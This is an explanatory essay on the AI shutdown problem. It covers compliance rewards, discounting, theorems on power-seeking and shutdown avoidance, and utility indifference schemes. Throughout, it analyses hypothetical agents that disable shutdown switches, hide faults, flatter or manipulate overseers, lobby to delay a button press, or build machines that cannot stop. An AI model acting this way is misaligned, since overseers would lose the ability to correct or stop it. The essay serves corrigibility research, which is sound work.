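| 99r at shutdown | 99.5r | −0.5r | 0.5r | −0.5r |
| 150r at shutdown | 124.9r | −25.9r | −24.9r | 25.1r |

The compliance reward is just large enough to stop the robot from escaping. But a one-in-ten chance of persuading the overseer is now worth about ten steps of task reward. The robot could hide its faults, flatter her or make itself hard to replace while still obeying her every command.

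The payment of 99r leaves the robot with almost nothing to gain from either resisting shutdown or seeking it. This makes it the most attractive option in the table, but it works only if the overseer knows the robot's continuation value to within about one per cent.

### Promises that look different up close

An agent may consider an offer long before anyone asks it to shut down, when it could still disable the switch. Under exponential discounting, where the discount factor γ is constant, the agent's ranking of two future rewards does not change as they approach. Suppose the agent can comply and receive 30 when the request comes, or resist and receive 100 ten steps later. Seen from d steps before the request, these rewards are worth 30γ^d and 100γ^(d+10). Both contain the factor γ^d, so the distance d does not affect the choice. At every distance, the agent prefers the 100 if γ is above about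 0.887 and the 30 if γ is lower.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern by dividing a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k sets the degree of impatience. With k = 1, when the shutdown request comes, the agent values the immediate compliance reward at 30 and the reward of 100 ten steps later at 100/11, or about 9, so it obeys. Twenty steps before the request, the values were 30/21 = 1.4 and 100/31 = 3.2, so the agent would have given up as much as 1.8 units of immediate reward to secure the 100, for example by disabling the switch. Its preference shifts to the compliance reward between four and three steps before the request.

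Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) showed that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the relative weights it gives to future dates never change.

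Strotz also described two options for a person who foresees that she will change her mind. She can bind herself in advance, or she can choose the best plan among those she will carry out. For an agent facing shutdown, binding itself could mean disabling the switch. If it can't do that, it may accept that it will obey and plan accordingly. An agent that does not foresee its change of mind may be safer. Twenty steps before the request, it plans to resist when the time comes and sees no need to act yet. When the request arrives, it obeys. Better self-knowledge could therefore make a hyperbolic agent harder to control, even if its preferences stayed the same.

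The payment needed to stop the coffee robot from resisting can depend heavily on when the robot makes its decision. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, expects another 1,000 steps of work after the request, and loses one step's reward, r, whenever it resists. A payment of 6.5r is enough when the request comes, but the overseer has to promise about 61r to stop the robot from disabling the switch twenty steps earlier. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 and an endless job needs 99r at the moment of the request and slightly less twenty steps earlier, so a payment of 99r is enough for both decisions.

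The required reward also depends on the job's length. With a million steps left, the hyperbolic robot needs a reward of 13.4r when the request comes. If the job never ends, no finite reward is enough, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Steep discounting of the near future therefore doesn't guarantee that a small reward will be enough.

A delayed reward must also be larger. If the overseer spends 100 steps checking that the robot obeyed, and the robot values reward credited to it after shutdown, the reward needed at γ = 0.99 rises from 99r to about 270r. The hyperbolic robot would need 101 times the reward it would need without the delay.

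Limiting how far ahead an agent looks can also cause reversals. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards in the current step and the next. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the step after that for 3/4, and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never stops and earns nothing. If an overseer raised her offer at each step because the agent's task reward was growing, the agent might likewise keep postponing shutdown forever. Lattimore and Hutter add that such failures seem rare in game-playing programs, which often use a fixed look-ahead, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

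### Time preferences of language models

Researchers have measured how language models discount the future by giving them choices like those in experiments on people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offered models $1,000 now or between 0.5 and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the study estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

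These results do not show that the models reverse their preferences. One of the two options was always available immediately, so the study never tested whether a model changed its ranking as both rewards came closer. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent could have a hyperbolic discount curve today and still keep to its plans if it kept the same relative weights for future dates. The model would reverse its preferences only if it applied the same curve afresh at each later date. That is plausible for a model that starts each conversation without memory of the last, but it needs a separate test. The choices also involved hypothetical money, which people can invest, rather than the model's own operation or reward.

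Studies disagree on whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to 1,000 dollars and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted delayed rewards more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question test and found models more patient than people. The models had discount rates (k) below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. With delays measured in days, as is usual for this test, a sum loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after more than 200 days for the models. The two studies used different models and different questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

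The same model can also give different answers in different circumstances. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also raised a small model's odds of giving a long-term answer about 3.4-fold by adding a signal to its internal activity. An overseer who calculated a compliance reward from answers in one setting would have little reason to expect the same discounting in another.

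Some apparent time preferences may be failures of reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model the study focused on, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

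*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's discount factor together with its tendency to plan only one step ahead and the inconsistency of its choices, to avoid confusing impatience with flawed decision-making. A model that accepts a small reward for complying with shutdown may care little about the distant future, or it may have failed to consider what it would lose. In the second case, better planning alone could make the same reward too small to secure compliance.

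## Do more patient agents resist shutdown more?

A more patient coffee robot resists shutdown more, because a higher discount factor always gives it more to lose. The same holds in Saklakov's model of confrontation. If people shut the agent down with probability 0.1 at each step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the most it would give up to avoid shutdown, from 3.74r to about 90r.

These calculations assume that the designer knows the agent's reward. In practice, she may not know what a trained agent values, and some agents would prefer to be shut down, like the maze robot that loses 1 unit per step. Researchers have therefore tried to prove what agents would do across a wide range of possible goals.

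### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the environment fixed and varied the reward. They proved that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. A reward function gives each state a number, and the same numbers can be reassigned to the states in every possible order. A choice is optimal for most reward functions if, for any starting set of numbers, at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

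Suppose an agent can stay forever in the off state or in any of three rooms, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step are assigned to these four places in some order. After shutdown, the agent receives the off state's reward at every step. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes wherever the reward is 4. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 put the 4 in the off state and 18 put it in a room. Three quarters of the assignments therefore favour avoiding shutdown, but only because there are three rooms and one off state.

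Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, at a moment when a ghost will catch the player if it goes left. That move leads straight to the "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

The shutdown theorem covers only agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Turner and colleagues also proved a result for every γ, but it applies only when the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow the other, with only the names of the states changed. They concede that few environments have this symmetry.

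Neither result compares agents that differ in patience, but we can do so with a small example. Suppose an agent must choose between entering an off state permanently and entering a corridor. From the corridor, it must move at the next step to one of two rooms and stay there. The rewards for the off state, the corridor and the two rooms are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. If γ is below 1/3, the agent avoids shutdown in 12 of the 24 arrangements, because it mostly compares the off state with the corridor. It avoids shutdown in 14 arrangements for γ between 1/3 and 2/3 (leaving aside a tie at exactly 0.5), and in 16 for higher values. More patience increases the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown, because the choice of rooms matters more.

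Greater patience does not make every agent resist shutdown more. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 3, the off state 2, and the rooms 1 and 0. With a discount factor γ below 0.5, the agent enters the corridor to get the 3. With a higher γ, it chooses shutdown because it would otherwise earn 1 instead of 2 on every step after the corridor.

A designer who rewards compliance chooses the reward function deliberately, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. But in their setting, a one-off reward for shutting down does not influence an agent that maximises average reward, because any such reward, however large, averages to zero over an endless future. This is the limit of the earlier formula, in which the break-even reward grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

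Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach to agents that learn, explore or choose imperfectly. Its argument depends on the agent being retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards for different outcomes can redirect its choice from one set of actions to another.

### Goals that fit the training

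Training rules out many of the goals that Turner and colleagues count. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only those that remain. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in every state it visited during training is the best behaviour for that goal.

Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When the designers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

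Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited the off state or any other state it can reach from there, so a training-compatible goal can assign any rewards to them. Unlike in Turner and colleagues' model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, though it can collect the reward for being in a room repeatedly.

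Suppose the agent has learned a goal that gives 10 for shutting down and 2 per step for being in the room next door. With γ = 0.75, the discounted value of staying in the room forever is 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and staying in the room is worth 10/(1 − 0.75) = 40, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals fit the training equally well because their rewards differ only in states that training never visited.

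Swapping the rewards for shutdown and for staying in the room turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it, but many goals that favour avoiding shutdown still do so after the swap. For example, if shutdown gives 5 and the room gives 4 per step, the agent carries on because staying is worth 16 in total. With the rewards swapped, it still carries on, because staying is worth 20 and shutdown is worth 4.

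The swap is certain to work if the discounted number of visits to the room is greater than 1. If n different places meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding it. A room that takes d steps to reach, and where the agent can then stay, has a discounted visit count of

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,d-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

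The more distant a room is, therefore, the more patient an agent must be for that room to meet the condition. The table shows this for four rooms that are 1, 5, 20 and 100 steps away along separate one-way corridors.

| Discount factor γ | Rooms with a visit count above 1 | Minimum share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4/5 |

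Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a higher discount factor γ raises the proportion of goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Their proof shows only that a lower bound on this proportion rises with γ. The actual proportion may be well above that bound at every γ.

The result depends on several assumptions. The agent learns a goal in training, and training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with that training. The environment has finitely many states and actions. Rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent that expected losses could do better by shutting down. The discount factor is high enough for at least one state to meet the condition. The agent can't reach any state that it saw in training.

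The last assumption restricts the theorem to shutdowns that lead to a state the agent did not visit in training, which limits what the result implies about compliance rewards. If the overseer has already trained the agent to accept shutdown for a reward, and every shutdown leads to the same off state, then the agent has visited that state in training. The swap might then produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's trained behaviour.

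Krakovna and Kramar prove that, in their model, the visit count of any place the agent can keep returning to grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It follows, without any counting of goals, that an agent that gets any positive reward in such a place will avoid shutdown if it is patient enough, however large the one-off reward for shutting down.

### Paying to stay on, or to be switched off

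In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Thornley sets out conditions on an agent's preferences and proves what follows from them, rather than counting goals.

His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that interfering with the button doesn't matter to it in itself.

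An agent could leave the button alone if it had no preference either way, but the Second Theorem implies that useful agents will often have a preference. Thornley describes an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. For example, if it valued a short life with 3 facts exactly as much as a long life with 2, it would have to prefer that short life to a long one with 1 fact.

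The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to influence the button, and its main conditions are Completeness, Transitivity and Patience. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally. It rules out gaps in the agent's preferences, where the agent prefers neither option and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

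An agent satisfies Patience in a given situation if it would accept an earlier loss for some larger gain later, and would turn down an earlier gain to avoid a large enough later loss. Thornley also assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent cares only about when someone presses the shutdown button and how well the agent does at each step.

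The proof compares a long life with a short life that is identical until someone ends it by pressing the shutdown button. Completeness implies that the agent prefers the long life, prefers the short life, or values them equally.

If the agent prefers the long life to the short one, then by Patience there is a version of the long life it likes even more, with a loss before the button would have been pressed and a larger gain afterwards. By Transitivity, the agent also prefers this version to the short life, so it would accept the early loss to stay on and collect the later gain.

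An agent that prefers the short life also prefers it to any worse version of the long life. Patience guarantees that there is a worse version with an early gain and a larger later loss, so the agent would give up that early gain to be switched off. An agent that values the two lives equally would make an early sacrifice to be switched off in some cases and to stay on in others.

Thornley illustrates this with the fact-finding agent. He argues that a useful agent should at least prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1, whatever happens later. Suppose someone will press the shutdown button at step 3 in either case. The agent then prefers "0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, 0 facts, shutdown". If it sees no value in an extra step without discoveries, it is indifferent between "50 facts, 0 facts, shutdown" and "50 facts, shutdown". By Transitivity, it prefers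 "0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, shutdown", so it would give up all 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2.

This doesn't take much patience. An agent that discounts exponentially values the 101 later facts at 101γ, which is more than 50 whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.495.

The example leads to preventing shutdown only because of the extra assumption about the empty step. The theorem also allows for causing shutdown. The maze robot would give up as much as 9 units at γ = 0.9 to be switched off before its next step, and as much as 99 units at γ = 0.99. In both the maze and the coffee shop, a more patient robot would give up more, either to stay on if it expects gains or to be switched off if it expects losses.

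With a fixed compliance reward, whether an agent seeks or resists shutdown also depends on its patience. A reward of 50r at shutdown would lead the coffee robot to seek shutdown at γ = 0.9 and resist it at γ = 0.99.

Thornley argues from the Third Theorem that agents generally need more patience to be more useful, but that more patient agents will also sacrifice more to influence their shutdown buttons. Each step lasts only as long as one action, so an agent that never accepted a small loss for a later gain would appear to be flailing wildly. The safety of a more patient agent then depends on whether people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

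The theorem proves that patient agents are willing to make sacrifices. The connection between patience and usefulness is a separate, informal premise, which is plausible for an agent that runs a factory or a research project but much less so for one that answers a single question. The theorem also does not give the size of the sacrifice in a particular case, though the break-even formula does for a constant task reward.

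Training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button might not escape the trade-off. Thornley argues that the resulting aversion could be too narrow or too weak. He considers giving up Completeness, the idea behind POST, more promising.

### What the critics dispute

The share of goals that favour resistance predicts how likely an agent is to resist only if the agent is about equally likely to end up with any of those goals or the others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this assumption in Turner and colleagues' argument. For example, a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of value assignments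 that favour a crime, but hardly makes a crime more likely.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a similar objection against Krakovna and Kramar. Their assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely implies that an agent learns nothing from training about states it has not visited. But a language model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if none appeared in its training. An agent might similarly learn from familiar shutdown requests to comply with unfamiliar ones. Thorstad accepts that developers may have reason to worry if current training includes too few such requests, but notes that this concern doesn't come from the theorem.

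This is a strong objection to treating three quarters, or n/(n + 1), as the probability that an agent will resist. It also removes the reason to expect the proportion of real agents that resist to match the table. But patience still affects whether an agent with a given goal resists. An agent that gets 1 unit per step in a room and 1,000 units for shutting down avoids shutdown at γ above 0.999, however it acquired that goal.

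Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much the share of reward functions that favour resisting shutdown depends on how a modeller describes shutdown. The example replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If the earlier example with three rooms had ten Dreamland states, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 10/13 of the arrangements, or about 77 per cent. A sensible agent might see little difference between counting sheep and being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Greater patience would increase the share of reward functions that favour resistance when shutdown is a single state, but reduce it when shutdown is Dreamland.

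Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partially defends the idea that most goals favour survival, without counting states in this way. He treats an agent's options as the probabilities it can give to different final outcomes. A dead agent can no longer influence these probabilities. A living agent could produce the same ones by doing nothing, and can usually produce others as well, so it typically has more options. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set of options, and may accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

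This argument fails if there is a compliance reward that the agent values. An agent that survives and does nothing can't obtain a reward given only for shutting down, so survival no longer includes everything that shutdown offers. The agent's preference then depends on its goals, including how much it values the reward.

Tarsney himself doubts that such arguments can predict much when each option offers something the other lacks. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations by which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first situation, where it is certain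 to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25 per cent instead of 11.

Tarsney argues that this limitation matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because agents with almost any goal would find such power attractive. His model assigns values to final outcomes and has no discount factor, so it provides no evidence for or against the link between patience and resistance to shutdown.

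Thorstad objects to Thornley that an agent's preferences may change when a human asks it to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request could also change its beliefs. If people want to shut it down, the agent has reason to think that continuing would cause harm, and if it cares about that harm, it may now want to be shut down.

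The part of this objection about respect for the request challenges the First Theorem's condition that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. The Third Theorem doesn't have that condition, but it does assume that an agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when someone presses the button. An agent that also minds disobeying could therefore fall outside the theorem. The theorem still applies if the agent's dislike of disobedience counts as a loss at the step when it disobeys. The dislike then acts like the penalty c in the break-even formula, and a patient enough agent with a constant task reward would accept the loss and disobey.

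An agent's beliefs about its future affect whether it prefers to be shut down or to keep running. If a request leads the agent to believe that its future holds more harm than good, the Third Theorem implies that it may make sacrifices to be shut down. A patient agent would give more weight to harm in the distant future, so patience could make it more willing to comply in this case.

Both of Thorstad's papers are mainly about whether arguments of this kind show that artificial agents threaten humanity with catastrophe. He notes that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent could have some reason to avoid shutdown but be unwilling to disempower humanity to do so. This is a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues fill it only with a conjecture that patient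 agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. But a compliance reward could fail long before any catastrophe, for instance if a patient agent quietly disabled its shutdown switch.

A more basic doubt is whether trained agents weigh future reward as the theorems assume. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an agent, says it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. Turner later argued that trained agents do not normally optimise reward, and the paper says this argument applies to his theorem too.

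## Can the reward be set to cancel the incentive exactly?

A fixed compliance reward becomes too small when the agent's continuation value rises above it. Under utility indifference, the agent instead receives a shutdown reward equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. This reward adjusts automatically when the task reward, the discount factor or the length of the job changes.

### The correcting term

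Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system that planned to betray people would take control of the detonator first. But if the system valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, that step would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the detonator alone.

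Armstrong's construction links the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. Let V₁ be the utility (a score for how well an outcome serves the system's goals) that the system expects if the explosives go off, and V₀ the utility it expects if they don't. If they go off, the correction subtracts V₁ from the system's utility and adds V₀. The system then expects V₀ either way, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion. The designers need access to the system's utility function, but they don't have to understand what the system values.

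Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button that people press. In their model the agent takes an action a, people either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a final action. The designers supply a normal utility U_N for the agent's job and a shutdown utility U_S that favours shutting down. The agent maximises

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

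with the correcting term

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press},\, a] \;-\; E[U_S \mid \text{press},\, a]$$

where E stands for the expected value. The first part compensates the agent for what it would have gained without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part takes away what it expects to get from U_S, so it has no reason to cause one either.

For the coffee robot with r = 1 and γ = 0.95, continuing is worth 19. Suppose U_S is 0 if the robot shuts down after a press and −100 if it keeps working. The correcting term is then 19 − 0 = 19. After a press, the robot gets 19 for shutting down and −81 for continuing to work, so it shuts down. Before the press, it expects 19 whether or not the press happens, and Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

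### How exact the balance has to be

Suppose a program calculates the robot's compliance reward but underestimates the robot's continuation value by 5 per cent. At γ = 0.95 the reward is 18.05 instead of 19, so the robot gains 0.95 by resisting. At γ = 0.999 the correct reward is 999, and the same percentage error raises the gain from resisting to about 50.

If resisting costs the robot one cup of coffee, the 5 per cent error is harmless at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.999 the estimate has to be within about 0.1 per cent. In general, the largest underestimate that still leaves the robot willing to obey is a fraction

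$$\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma r}$$

of the correct payment, where c is the cost of resisting. The balance therefore becomes harder to maintain as the agent becomes more patient. An overestimate of 5 per cent also does no harm at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.999 the robot would gain 49 by getting itself shut down at once.

A reward that is too large isn't necessarily safer than one that is too small, because it makes the agent seek shutdown whether or not anything is wrong. Thorstad does leave the rule against causing shutdown out of his version of the problem, but his reason applies to cases where the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, when it may be good for the agent to encourage people to stop it.

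Many of these errors disappear if the agent's own estimate sets the compliance reward. A question on an online forum, *What is wrong with this approach to corrigibility*, proposes a button that does this, and points out that many reinforcement learning programs already store the estimate as an explicit number. A robot that wrongly valued its future at 18.05 would also accept 18.05 as full compensation. The reward would still fail to cancel the incentive exactly if the number that sets it differed from the value the robot uses when it decides. This could happen if the robot learns something new after the program has read the number, or if it plans more carefully than the stored estimate allows for. One reply warns that noise in the agent's model of the world could still make it prefer to prevent the button press.

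### Ways around the button

The payment compensates the agent for shutdown, but not for other benefits of avoiding the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how much this omission can matter. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which, but the robot doesn't. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50, so it takes the risk whatever the human advises. The risky action is bad in half of these cases, so the human loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than she can gain in the other cases.

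A button that always works would protect the human, unless the robot can take a route on which she has no chance to press it. Suppose that on shutdown the robot receives exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected from the point where she can press the button. A trivial gain is then enough to make the faulty robot take that route, as it was for the system that reuses the button's hardware, and the human again expects a loss.

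The designers could instead set the reward equal to the most the robot could gain by avoiding shutdown in any way, including by taking detours. The robot would then be indifferent, so the reward would not determine its choice. The designers could tell it to follow the human's advice whenever two options are equally good. But it would then defer to her whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

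### Successors and repairs

An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when someone presses the button, but it won't do so if this would delay its work even slightly.

The correcting term can make the agent ignore damage done after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent can build two kinds of machine. Machines that can stop give a normal utility of 100 and a shutdown utility of 0. Machines that can't stop are slightly quicker to build and give a normal utility of 101, but they do great damage after a press, for a shutdown utility of −1,000. The correcting term is the normal utility minus the shutdown utility, which is 100 for the first kind and 101 + 1,000 = 1,101 for the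 second. After a press, the agent's total is therefore 0 + 100 = 100 with the first kind and −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 with the second, so it prefers the machines that can't stop, whether or not it expects a press. Greater damage wouldn't change its choice, because the correcting term would grow by the same amount.

Armstrong had expected that a system that redesigns itself would keep the correction unless it had a particular reason to drop it, but he warned that this was not guaranteed. For example, another agent might threaten to blow up any system that had the correction, or the system might come to value betrayal more in situations the correction doesn't cover. The result of Soares and colleagues is more worrying, because a minor saving of time or computing power is enough reason to drop the correction.

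### Raising the payment

The agent can also gain by increasing the compensation it receives when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent receives that same amount as compensation after tails. Building the arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10 without making heads more likely.

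This could lead an agent to take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news.

The trick doesn't work with Armstrong's quantum measurement, because the measurement's outcome is independent of everything that came before. The system learns nothing about its luck from the fact that the explosives didn't go off. But people press a shutdown button for reasons, which an agent can influence.

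An agent may also make real improvements that nobody will use. Suppose the coffee robot, at γ = 0.95, knows that someone will shut it down at the next step. It can make one last cup now or build a machine that would double its later output. If it makes the cup, it gets 1 now and a payment of 19 one step later, worth 1 + 0.95 × 19 = 19.05 in total. If it builds the machine, it gets nothing now, but the payment doubles to 38, worth 0.95 × 38 = 36.1. The robot therefore builds the machine, even though it will shut down before using it.

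### When indifference does produce obedience

Carey and Everitt worked out what else has to be true for utility indifference to give people control. They call a human vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. Their theorem has four conditions:

- If the agent does its job as well as it can on the assumption that no request will come, the human remains vigilant.
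- After any such behaviour, the agent is still able to shut down completely, including any subagents it has built.
- Whatever the agent does, the human may or may not ask for shutdown, and both have a probability above zero.
- Whatever the agent does, shutting it down does the human no harm on average.

Under these conditions, and with a large enough penalty for ignoring a request, the agent obeys every request that can actually occur. The reward contributes little to this result, because the conditions already assume the properties that overseers wanted from a corrigible agent. The first condition assumes that the agent's ordinary work won't mislead the human, and the second that it won't leave behind machines that can't stop.

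Carey and Everitt also give a case where the first condition fails. A human wants shutdown half the time and asks for it when she does, unless the system manipulates her. Manipulation earns the system extra reward for its job and sometimes keeps her from asking. The indifferent system manipulates her and then obeys whatever instruction she gives. Her average payoff is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down. An indifferent chatbot could similarly flatter its users because flattery makes conversations longer. Even if it gained nothing from making them less likely to end the conversation, the flattery would affect them in the same way.

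### Planning for both instructions

One repair, causal indifference, changes how the agent thinks about a request. Utility indifference leads it to plan for the cases in which no request comes. A causally indifferent agent imagines that someone sets the instruction by hand, once to "continue" and once to "shut down", and looks for the plan with the highest sum

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{continue})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{shut down})]$$

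where "do" marks an instruction that the agent treats as fixed from outside. The agent can't raise this sum by influencing which instruction it gets. The mechanical arm is useless to it, because the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails when someone else fixes the instruction. On the building site, machines that can stop score 100 + 0 = 100 and those that can't score 101 − 1,000 = −899, so it builds the first kind.

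Carey and Everitt proved that weaker conditions are enough for this version. Some obedient plan has to exist, and the agent's best plans have to keep the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless. But a causally indifferent agent still has no reason to keep the human well informed, and in the example above it manipulates her just as the other agent does. It maintains the parts that carry out a shutdown but not those that deliver the request, because it imagines that the request has already arrived.

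Imagining the instruction in this way gives the agent strange beliefs. Taylor's (2016) *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers people who try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and use bombs instead. An agent that plans for a button that stays up even when people want to press it may also have to plan for the bombs. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs if the button fails was a brittle and unrealistic solution. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* extends causal reasoning to longer tasks by giving the agent one subagent for each time at which someone could first press the button, and one for the case in which nobody does. This extension has the same shortcomings as the simpler version.

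### A corrected car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) keeps the payment but calculates it differently. Holtman simulated an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2, and the agent should then switch to electric cars. At any step, it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

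Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman first tried seven different rewards for electric cars after the press, and only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a delay, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

Alternatively, the agent can calculate the payment when the button is pressed, as the value of continuing its normal job from that point minus the value of switching to the new one. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any lobbying strength Holtman tested. The calculation starts from the agent's situation at the press, so an agent that has had bad luck isn't paid the average value of the lucky cases. Holtman tested this with a gamble that either doubled one step's production or reduced it to nothing, and an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with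 a correction based on Soares and colleagues' version took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent took it at 60 per cent and refused it at 40 per cent, as if the arm weren't there.

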